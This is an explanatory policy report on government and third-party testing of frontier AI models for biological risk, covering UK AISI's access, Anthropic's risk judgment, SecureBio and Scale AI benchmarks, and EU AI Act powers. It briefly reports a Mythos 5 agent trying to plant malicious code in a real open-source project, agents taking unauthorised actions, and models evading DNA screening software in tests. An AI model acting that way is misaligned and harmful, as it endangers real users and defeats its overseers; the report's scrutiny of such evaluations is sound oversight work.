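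That launch came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep the new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. When *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarised the report, neither company had responded to questions. If Politico was right, Mythos 5.1 was no longer an isolated case.

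### What is confirmed

The best evidence about UK access to Mythos 5.1 is a letter from Henry de Zoete, the director of UK AISI, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The committee had asked in July to meet the institute and waited almost two months for an answer. On 7 September Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete and demanded a reply by the 15th. Byrne didn't mention Mythos 5.1, but in his letter, published that month, de Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* attributes this statement to the institute.

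| Claim | Best public evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No organisation outside the US had Mythos 5.1 | De Zoete's letter, consistent with Anthropic's announcement | Confirmed |
| UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release | Cabinet Office statement | Confirmed, without details |
| Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because Washington asked it to | Suspicions of British officials, relayed by an unnamed source in the Financial Times | Unconfirmed |
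| The White House asked both companies to hold back the models of 22 September | Unnamed sources and an unnamed US official in Politico | Reported, but not confirmed by either company |

De Zoete's letter confirms that UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 but doesn't explain why, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. An American request is plausible, but so are other explanations. In July, during a UK AISI hacking test, a Mythos 5 agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project, and Anthropic later paused some outside hacking evaluations. Such a pause might explain a delay to hacking tests, but it wouldn't explain withholding the model from biologists. The loss of access is also puzzling because, as eWeek notes, UK AISI could test Mythos 5 even though the US government had restricted that model to selected American organisations too.

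The White House request has somewhat better support, because a senior US official defended it to Politico, claiming that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". That seems to conflict with the British test of Astra, unless the policy concerns the order of testing. OpenAI had submitted Astra to the American review and could have sent it to London afterwards.

Getting access to a model second can be almost as bad for UK AISI as not getting access at all. Under the June executive order, American agencies may have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. If they used all 30 days and the company released the model on the 31st, UK AISI would have no time to test it before release, even though nobody had refused the institute access.

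### October and November

In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that UK AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others, so it is unclear from the announcement whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. Ministers have never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely, but Narayan credited its access to "the conversations we've had" and acknowledged that it might not last, saying "When you’re reliant on someone else’s technology, you have to be clear-eyed".

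UK AISI also continued to study the older model. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, published on 23 October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the July incident. They recreated the original test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. These experiments required access to Mythos 5, so the working relationship had probably survived, at least for models already released.

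On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted an international agreement on AI when Britain hosts the G20 in 2027. Independent verification is one of the proposed agreement's principles, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation. The government was therefore still relying on voluntary cooperation at that point.

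### How Anthropic reached its biological judgment

Anthropic itself made the most important biological decision about Mythos 5.1 while UK AISI had no access to the model. Its system card of 1 September concludes that the model has reached CB-1, for known weapons, but not CB-2, for novel ones. To reach CB-2, a model would have to replace the expert talent whose scarcity, in Anthropic's view, limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic holds this judgment "with some uncertainty".

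The CB-1 finding was the easier one because Anthropic had already treated several earlier models the same way, and an error would mostly mean unnecessary safeguards. An error on CB-2 would be far worse. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so it would be protecting a more dangerous model with safeguards it had chosen for a less dangerous one.

Anthropic used both human-run and automated evaluations. In the human-run evaluations, people with and without expertise tried to get serious help from the model. The automated evaluations gave the model scientific problems that require some of the same skills as weapons work. Two of the automated evaluations bear on CB-2. One tests modelling and designing RNA sequences, and the other tests predicting which versions of the outer shell of AAV, a harmless virus that researchers use in gene therapy, will package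 genetic material.

The human-run evaluations were the main evidence for placing the model below CB-2. Mythos 5.1 fell short in strategic judgment and in generating expert-level ideas, and its technical guidance was poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence did not reliably indicate whether it was right. Yet Anthropic reports that the model leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences, including protein design and organic chemistry. The case for placing it below CB-2 therefore depends on abilities that are harder to score than the ones it does very well on.

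Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in-house. It says outside evaluators contribute to its risk findings and launch decisions, and its summary says that METR, a research non-profit, tested how well the model does AI research. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's own. Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of chemical and biological risk.

### Few experts and a small budget

Outside reviewers who examined the published evidence agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but they criticized how strongly the evidence supports that conclusion.

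They calculated that the human-run evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. So few experts provide thin evidence. If a share *q* of all suitable experts would judge the model capable, the chance that *n* experts picked at random would all judge it incapable is (1 − *q*)^*n*. With three experts, this chance stays above 5% until *q* reaches 63%, so by the usual 95% standard, even a unanimous verdict would be compatible with most suitable experts disagreeing. Ten unanimous experts would lower the limit to 26%, and thirty to about 10%.

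This undervalues experts by treating them like voters. A chemist who finds a fatal error in the model's plan has produced evidence, no matter how many colleagues would have missed it. But the experts were judging qualities such as strategic sense, on which specialists can reasonably differ, so the number of experts does matter here.

The second criticism is about elicitation. In the RNA task, Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which cost about $50 at list prices. The reviewers estimated that Anthropic pays scientists in this field $150 to $250 an hour, so a person's time on the task would cost $300 to $750. Allowing for the model's other resources, they thought the human participants had two to ten times the resources the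 model had.

The concern about the token budget is fair, even though cost is a crude way to compare a person with a model and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words. Models often improve on hard problems when they can use far more tokens, and the scores on this task were apparently not near the maximum. Anthropic could settle the matter cheaply by running the task with one, three and ten million tokens and publishing all three scores. The budget would not be the problem if the scores barely differed, but if they were still rising at ten million, the published score would understate what a patient attacker could get for about $500 a run.

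The reviewers also worried that the tests were getting old. As far as they knew, the RNA task was the newest automated test for CB-2, and Anthropic had introduced it by 28 May. Expert evaluations take a long time, so a company that releases models every few weeks will find it hard to rely on them without good automated tests as well.

Their most serious complaint was that nobody outside Anthropic had checked the model for biological risks, even though the company had given outsiders a near-final version to test for some other risks. They proposed that an outside body read all of Anthropic's unpublished evidence, question the company and publish its own conclusion. SecureBio has already reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports in a similar way. Such a review wouldn't require new laboratory work or weeks of access to the model, so there would be time for it even before a hurried launch.

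### What a British test could have added

Testing by UK AISI might not have changed the verdict on CB-2. The models it had tested by late 2025 already beat experts on its troubleshooting questions, so another high score would have shown little about whether Mythos 5.1 could replace rare talent. UK AISI's plasmid tests would have been more informative, because models had struggled to complete a design. UK AISI could also have brought in more experts and tried larger budgets, which would have most strengthened Anthropic's evidence.

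The public might have learned nothing from early UK access, since UK AISI has not published a biology result for a named model. But if UK AISI had privately found something that contradicted Anthropic, the company would have learned of it while it could still add safeguards.

UK AISI could still test the filters on Fable 5.1, and filter testing is where its record is strongest. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, so its testers could attack the filters after the launch as ordinary customers. They wouldn't necessarily have the classifier scores, design details and unprotected versions that made the 2025 tests so productive. They may already have examined much of the system, because Anthropic had kept Fable 5's biological safeguards and UK AISI had received Fable 5 before its release. But the same weakness in those safeguards matters more when the model they protect is more capable.

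Anthropic relaxes Mythos 5.1's life-science filters for researchers in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says it developed in partnership with the US government. For these users, much of the protection comes from vetting, and a British test of the filters would have revealed little about how good the vetting is.

American officials may have done some of this work. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations similar to UK AISI. If CAISI was one of them and tested the model's biological capabilities, it has published nothing about the tests.

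### Who can withdraw access

In 2026, UK AISI had no protection against a developer withholding a model, or against the developer's home government asking or ordering it to do so. Its agreements were voluntary, and on 12 June Lutnick had shown that the American government could stop a willing company from sharing.

The two risks call for different remedies. Britain could deal with a reluctant company by passing a law that requires developers to submit models before selling them there. That law would do much less about an American export order, because a company caught between the two would probably keep its model out of Britain, and UK AISI would still have nothing to test. An agreement between the British and American governments would help with export orders, but it wouldn't oblige a company to cooperate. Nobody has explained the decision on Mythos 5.1, so it is unclear which remedy would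 have worked.

The threat of losing access could also affect a tester that never loses it. An institute that needs the goodwill of a company, and of that company's government, has a reason to soften its findings. Weeks before the release of Mythos 5.1, UK AISI reported that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and that 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5. There is no evidence that UK AISI lost early access to Mythos 5.1 because of this report, but any tester would notice the order of events. UK AISI's October study, which is unflattering to Mythos 5, suggests that the institute had not begun to soften its findings about Anthropic.

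## Biology tests built by SecureBio and Scale AI

Outside organizations built many of the biology tests in developers' system cards. A large share come from SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, affiliated with a research group at MIT. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited its tests in system cards or risk frameworks. SecureBio also has a biology research contract with CAISI and is involved in a contract for the EU's AI Office.

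A company's test and a government's test may therefore contain questions written by the same few people. If they do, the government's result is much less useful as a second opinion.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT. Ho and Berg found that it was one of the three question sets developers used most often to assess biological risk. Its 322 questions, some with pictures, cover practical laboratory work, such as isolating a virus, growing tissue or finding out why an experiment failed. SecureBio chose methods that could be used in medicine or in an attack, but left out overtly hazardous material.

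A model has to select every correct answer to get a question right. If a question listed five statements, any of which might be true, someone guessing would be right about once in 32 tries. Scores are therefore low, and the experts in Scale AI's study of novices averaged 22.2% on SecureBio's virology questions.

In April 2026 SecureBio (2026) measured an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 52.0%. This was higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test, though many of the experts had answered only some of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore every expert. SecureBio gives a margin of error of 0.3 points, which seems to reflect repeated runs of the same questions. By the formula used for LAB-Bench, using a different set of 322 questions could easily change the score by two or three points.

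Scores from different versions of the test are hard to compare. In 2025 OpenAI used a set of 350 SecureBio questions on which humans averaged 40%, nearly twice what experts scored in the novice study. Readers who see "SecureBio virology questions" in two system cards should check the human scores before comparing the models.

### Three tasks in ABC-Bench

The VCT measures whether a model knows what to do. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, describe a test of whether it can do some of the work, using programming tools and, on two of the three tasks, web search:

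- Fragment Design: plan short pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and that would join into a longer sequence
- Screening Evasion: do the same while disguising the sequence from the software that suppliers use to spot dangerous orders
- Liquid Handling Robot: write the code for a laboratory robot to join the pieces

Software checks the results and gives partial credit, so nobody has to judge a long written answer. SecureBio does not share the Screening Evasion prompt.

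For comparison, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists, who needed two years of Python programming and either a PhD or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours and earned $200 per task. They worked 175 hours in total.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts (average) | 33% | 22% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94% | 78% | 100% |
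| GPT-5.4 | 91% | Refused | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 39% | 51% |

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, and each beat the median expert on every task for which it gave enough answers to score. But beating the median expert may not have been difficult. Judging by its published percentile, Claude Sonnet 4 beat seven of the 13 experts on Screening Evasion, so the other six roughly matched or beat it. Since all 13 averaged only 22%, the bottom seven, including the median expert, must have scored very low.

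The human scores were lower partly because of programming. Biologists would normally plan DNA fragments with a dedicated design tool, and several lost marks through coding errors. The researchers acknowledge this and think that early feedback would also have raised the human scores. The pay was $200 for five hours, or $40 an hour, which is unlikely to have motivated participants much. The results are good evidence that models can do these tasks, but weaker evidence of how far ahead of a motivated expert they are.

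Refusals also left gaps in the results. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 refused Screening Evasion every time, even though the researchers had worded the request to hide its purpose. The refusals are a good sign for the safeguards, but they prevented the researchers from measuring the models' underlying ability. Testers who can't get a helpful-only version from the developer will have this problem more often as refusals improve.

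SecureBio also tried the robot task in a real laboratory, with OpenAI's o4-mini-high. A person showed the model photographs of the robot's deck and passed on any error messages, and the model corrected its code. All three attempts produced the right DNA. SecureBio adds in *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* that many barriers to an attack lie outside the test and that its findings don't show AI has definitively made weapons easier to develop.

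OpenAI and Anthropic both report results on these tasks in their system cards. The paper's tests were run with Inspect, software from UK AISI, so private testers borrow from the government too. Sharing software is less of a problem than sharing tasks. A bug in Inspect could distort everyone's scores, but its many users would have a chance to notice it.

### DualChem and CAISI's part in it

Scale AI published DualChem, its first benchmark with CAISI, in autumn 2026, more than a year and a half after the company and the government announced their research agreement in February 2025. According to FedScoop, Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Scale contributed its skill at building tests, and CAISI contributed knowledge of the risks and the ability to bring people together.

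DualChem has 600 questions on subjects including designing molecules and the procedures for making them. Experts chose the questions and PhD-level evaluators reviewed them. Most earlier chemistry tests used openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise. DualChem uses realistic, ambiguous questions, such as one about a process that could make either a useful or a dangerous substance.

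Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached roughly 67%. FedScoop gives no score for human chemists, so its figures don't show whether the models are better than a specialist. They also don't measure uplift, although Scale's research lead said help to novices was one of the things the team wanted to study.

The safeguard results show that models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's potential for misuse was. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dangerous, it usually answered. Scale expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. If these results hold up, a model's ability to label a request as risky is a poor guide to whether it will refuse, so testers have to measure the two separately.

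Scale has kept the questions out of circulation, which protects the test for now because models can't have learned them in training. It's less clear how independent the test will remain, because Scale builds evaluations for private companies as well as governments. If a developer bought similar questions from the same team, those questions would share some of DualChem's assumptions, even if the developer never saw DualChem's own questions.

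### Who wrote which test

Developers produce some of the evidence themselves. Anthropic organised the trials in which volunteers planned how to acquire a weapon, and both Anthropic and OpenAI arrange red-teaming sessions. The companies also set the thresholds that the results have to meet. Outsiders contribute much more to the question sets and automated tasks. *SecureBio*, an online digest of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, lists the VCT, a screening-evasion test and long virology tasks that SecureBio developed with the consultancy Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science.

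| Test | Who built it | Known users |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | SecureBio | Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers |
| ABC-Bench | SecureBio | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Long virology tasks | SecureBio, Deloitte, Signature Science | Anthropic |
| LAB-Bench | FutureHouse | CAISI, Anthropic |
| DualChem | Scale AI with CAISI | Scale AI, with CAISI as the intended user |
| Weapon-planning trials | Anthropic | Anthropic |
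| Private biology and chemistry questions | UK AISI | UK AISI |

Developers have good reason to use outside tests. A company that wrote its own questions could make them as easy or as hard as suited it, and nobody could compare its models with a competitor's. Shared tests remove much of that freedom. SecureBio also doesn't give developers the answers to its private tests and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train a model to do well on particular tasks.

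It is a problem when a government uses the same tests as the companies and presents the result as a separate check. CAISI did something close to this with LAB-Bench, which Anthropic was using by 2025. CAISI's contract with SecureBio could lead to the same overlap. Mueller and Donoughe describe the contract only as biology research and development, so CAISI may be buying new tests or ones the companies already have.

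### What a second clean result is worth

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of new models are dangerous, and that a company's test catches 70% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test would clear 60 of the 200 dangerous ones and 720 of the 800 safe ones, so the chance that a cleared model is dangerous is 60/780, or 7.7%.

A government institute then tests the 780 cleared models. If its test is as accurate as the company's and its errors are independent, it will clear 30% of the 60 dangerous models and 90% of the 720 safe ones. That leaves 18 dangerous models among the 666 that passed both tests, or 2.7%.

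Now suppose that the institute uses the company's tasks. A dangerous model that went undetected on them once will probably go undetected again. If the institute clears 90% of the dangerous models that the company missed and 99% of the safe ones that the company cleared, then both will have cleared about 767 models, of which 54 (7.0%) are dangerous.

| | Dangerous models cleared | Safe models cleared | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
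|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Company's test only | 60 | 720 | 7.7% |
| Company's test and a separate government test | 18 | 648 | 2.7% |
| Company's test and a government test with the same tasks | 54 | 713 | 7.0% |

When the government and the company use the same tasks, the government's testing lowers the estimated chance that the model is dangerous by less than one percentage point. A mediocre test with its own blind spots would lower it more than a good test that repeats the company's. For example, a separate government test that caught only 40% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, would leave the chance at 5.3%.

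The example assumes that the company ran its test properly and reported the result honestly. If either is in doubt, rerunning the same questions is more useful than the table indicates.

No two biology tests are completely separate, because their makers read the same papers and hire from the same small pool of virologists. SecureBio withholds some tasks from all outside organisations and compares models' scores on them with scores on the rest. This should show whether a model has memorised questions, but not whether the tests measure the right skills, because the same people wrote both sets.

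### SecureBio's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

SecureBio also tests models itself, which allows a comparison with the government institutes. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio had access to several versions, including a helpful-only one, and OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous questions. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

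SecureBio's summary of the work gives no access dates. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April, and three scientists spent about 22 hours questioning it by hand. This was no longer than the short periods government testers have had. SecureBio could work in so little time because its tests already existed.

GPT-5.6 Sol beat every human expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests and set a new record on three. On World-Class Bio, which tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, it scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5. In April SecureBio had measured an early GPT-5.5 at 53.2%, so the model version or test set-up evidently accounts for the several-point difference between the two GPT-5.5 scores. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of their performance on average.

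The helpful-only version also set a record on Screening Evasion. On most attempts it found a known way past one commercial screening program, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient in practice. The version with safeguards refused the task. SecureBio's scientists found that the model gave experts meaningful help with sensitive work but still needed human judgment.

Reading a model's answers can reveal faults that don't show up in a score. In both automated tasks and manual questioning, SecureBio noticed that GPT-5.5 sometimes refused and then gave part of the answer anyway. In one automated task, it declined to recommend a protein design tool for a risky purpose, then listed suitable ones. A tester who only counted refusals would have recorded that as a success for the safeguards. SecureBio didn't systematically try to jailbreak GPT-5.5, so an ordinary user could encounter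 this fault.

After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio tested the model's safeguards with BioTIER, a set of harmless, ambiguous and high-risk requests. The model answered 99% of the harmless requests properly but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, which SecureBio considers too dangerous to answer. The best models refuse more than 90%. The result is awkward for OpenAI, which describes its safeguard testing for GPT-5.6 as more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI could reply that it also relies on monitoring across conversations, and that BioTIER reflects SecureBio's opinion of what a model should refuse, though SecureBio is a specialist organisation.

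SecureBio published the model's name, its biology scores and an unflattering figure for its safeguards. Neither government institute has published anything like this since 2024. SecureBio's disclosure makes it harder to argue that the subject is too sensitive for a government to say anything about a particular product.

### SecureBio's rules and its ties to the companies

Under its published principles for these assessments, SecureBio shows developers its reports in advance. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information, but they have no authority to hide poor results. SecureBio also withholds details that could help an attacker, and says whether these cuts affect its conclusions. It commits to disclosing which versions it tested, how long it had access, and any doubts about whether that access was enough.

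SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs for some assessments and takes no money for others. Its rules require it to disclose the funding in each public report and forbid payment that depends on the result. These rules are sensible, but SecureBio helped write the standard they are based on, and nobody outside enforces it. SecureBio plans to keep publishing its own reports "when necessary and helpful for transparency and integrity", which does not commit it to publishing every result.

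SecureBio works more closely with developers than a single test would suggest. Mueller and Donoughe report that it licenses its tests to several frontier companies and has given them datasets and lists of dangerous topics, which were used in designing several models. It has also received grants from what they call the Foundation Model Forum, presumably the developers' Frontier Model Forum. SecureBio may therefore have to judge a model that it helped make safer, for a company that buys its tests. The BioTIER result suggests that these ties haven't stopped it from publishing unfavorable results. But a company that disliked such results could stop inviting SecureBio to test its models, just as a developer can leave out UK AISI.

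SecureBio complains in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* that access varies from one developer to another, that companies often decide what to test and that nothing requires them to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model the government buys, and to offer some protection from lawsuits to companies that submit their models and fix the problems. SecureBio would gain work from such a policy, but its complaint matches the experience of the government institutes.

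### Reviewing the evidence instead of the model

An outsider can also check a company's argument without retesting the model, as SecureBio did with one of the risk reports that Anthropic publishes every few months. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) argues that Anthropic should have arranged at least a review like this for Mythos 5.1.

METR did similar work on another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, about AI that automates research. Anthropic gave METR unpublished material, and METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. A reviewer can therefore see confidential evidence and still disagree with the company publicly. This kind of review is closer to checking a claim than most government testing has been, because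 the reviewer starts from the company's claim and looks for its weak points.

A review like this depends on the company's records. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was moderately reassured by the August edition, presuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". A review can also miss faults that the company itself has overlooked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in 2026. Anthropic had a model search the affected conversations, and staff then read 92 of the transcripts it flagged and found no clearly concerning misuse. A reviewer who read only the company's description of its filters would have had little chance of discovering that they were off.

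### What a state tester could add

SecureBio can already write hard questions, test a named model and publish the result, so a government institute that did only this would mostly duplicate SecureBio's work. The state has information about real attackers that SecureBio lacks, including which groups are trying to obtain a weapon, which methods they have chosen and where they have failed.

Liu and colleagues recommend designing tests around past attempts at bioterrorism, and point to a public database of them. Officials may also know of attempts that never became public, and that information could change what a test measures. If they learned that a group had the right materials but kept failing at one step, they could write 30 tasks about that step and give them more weight than a model's average score in virology. A model that is mediocre at virology overall could still solve the problem that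 was holding the group back.

Officials are also better placed to get DNA suppliers to cooperate. ABC-Bench covers the screening software, but Liu and colleagues want future tests to also cover the procedure around it. A government could ask suppliers how their staff would handle an order that the software had passed, and include those human checks in the test.

Classified knowledge can be wrong or out of date, and very few people can correct it. Developers would also have trouble fixing a fault if officials couldn't tell them which task had revealed it. There is no public sign so far that any test has used classified knowledge. The government's known contributions to DualChem were the choice of chemistry and its general expertise in risk, and FedScoop's account mentions no classified material.

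CAISI could get a separate test without doing all the work itself. It could pay SecureBio or Scale AI for tasks that no developer may license, have its own officials add tasks that depend on secret information, and publish how much of the final test any company had already used.

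## Legal powers to test under the EU AI Act, and the British debate

UK AISI and CAISI can test only what companies agree to hand over. By contrast, the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand access to a model and to fine a company that refuses. British ministers have talked about a law of their own but have so far kept to voluntary agreements.

The Commission's powers come from the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024 and has taken effect in stages. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

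### What the Commission can demand

Article 91 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, demand technical documentation and developers' reports on their models, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*. Article 92 lets the Office test the models themselves. According to the Commission's *Article 92* page, it can do so either to check compliance when the documents aren't enough or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel. A model that might help someone make a biological weapon would fit the second ground. Before testing, the Office must consult a board of member states' representatives. Its request for access must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines.

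*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, allows the Commission to request access to source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to alter the model's state during a test. This access can be as extensive as that of the company's own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off any logging that would record what the testers did. UK AISI asks developers for a similar guarantee but can't require one.

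Independent experts can do the testing on the Commission's behalf. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with one in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, which is probably realistic, since few people can test a model for biological risk. Companies can object to an expert but don't choose one.

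After a bad test result, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk or, in extreme cases, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, such as a risk of serious damage to health, the Commission can block a release before opening formal proceedings if the company appears to have broken the Act.

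Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has powers like these. But Article 92 does not provide for routine government testing before each release. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so a launch shouldn't surprise the AI Office. Before testing a model, the office would still have to establish its grounds, consult the board and issue a decision, and a company weeks from launch might well release the model first. Article 92 also doesn't require the Commission to publish what it finds.

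### What the Code of Practice requires on biology

Day to day, the AI Office depends on tests that developers run or commission. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet the Act's duties. Signing it is voluntary and does not prove that a company complies with the Act.

Signatories must always assess four risks, including the risk that a model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. They have to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and leave a margin for error in case their tests understated the model's abilities. Their testers must try at least as hard to draw out those abilities as a realistic attacker would. A signatory may release a model only if the risks are acceptable, but the company sets the criteria and judges whether the model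 meets them.

The Code also requires tests by qualified outside evaluators, with enough time (at least 20 business days in most cases) and, where appropriate, a helpful-only version of the model. A developer can do without them in two situations:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier.
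- The developer searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model will rarely qualify as similarly safe, because flagships tend to set records on capability tests. GPT-5.6 Sol set records on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests. A developer would also struggle to claim that nobody could test its model for biological risk, since SecureBio assessed GPT-5.5 in eight days. Yet Anthropic disclosed no outside biological assessment of Mythos 5.1 or Fable 5.1. A company could send such an assessment to the AI Office alone, so outsiders can't easily tell whether developers are following this part of the Code.

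Another weakness is that the developer appoints the evaluators. The first draft would have had signatories arrange external testing before release, "such as by the AI Office", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final rules on outside evaluation don't mention the AI Office as a tester.

The rules on publication are better than any public terms of the voluntary agreements with UK AISI or CAISI. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories can't delay or block publication of the findings for more than 30 business days unless disclosure would materially increase the risk. Companies could invoke that exception more plausibly in biology than in almost any other field.

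Signatories must also prepare a report for the AI Office before they release a model. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable and include the test results, at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The Office can ask for more samples. Officials can use this material to check the company's argument without running the model themselves, much as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

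Specialised biology models may escape these duties. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) find the Act's wording ambiguous about whether ESM3, a model trained on proteins, falls into this category. They argue that it should, because its developer would then have to assess how an attacker might misuse it.

### What the Commission has done since August

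The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, Borak reported on 26 August (*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The requests followed the summer's hacking incidents and mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). The Commission didn't name the recipients or mention biology. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

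A request of this kind can lead to a formal investigation. There has been no public sign since then that the Commission has ordered access to a model, tested one for biological risk under Article 92, or restricted or fined anyone. The AI Office may still have held technical talks with companies, which leave little public trace. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes such talks as the office's "first tool of choice".

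The Office has been preparing to test for biological risk. It hired a consortium led by FAR.AI, which had attacked GPT-5's safeguards on OpenAI's behalf, to monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI. SecureBio (2026), a consortium member, announced in February that over three years it would adapt its existing tests for the Commission, write new ones to fill gaps, and compare models with human experts. The existing tests include the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers already use. Rerunning it would add little to their results, so most of the contract's value lies in the new tests.

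Staffing also limits the AI Office. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 in the safety unit alone. In their 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited UK AISI as the model for recruiting. UK AISI sought out candidates, hired quickly and paid technical staff far more than governments usually do. It attracted people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind although it had no regulation to enforce.

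### GovAI's criticisms

GovAI, a research organisation, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* on 19 October 2026. The report concludes that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, document them and report them to the AI Office. GovAI belongs to the consortium that is building the Office's tests, so it has some interest in stricter rules, but other evidence supports much of its case.

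GovAI first complains that companies use different methods, human baselines and reporting formats, so their results are hard to compare. Even SecureBio's virology questions come in versions with very different human averages. GovAI also found that companies mostly test the ordinary public product and pay less consistent attention to "trusted access" programmes, in which vetted users get a less restricted model. Finally, the AI Office has limited insight into how companies monitor and respond to new biological findings before and after release.

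The report makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five. Developers should:

- evaluate the biological risks of trusted access
- set up processes for monitoring after release, escalating problems and reporting incidents
- report how well their safeguards work and how well they withstand attack
- state in advance which response follows when a model crosses each capability threshold
- report biological uplift in a standard format

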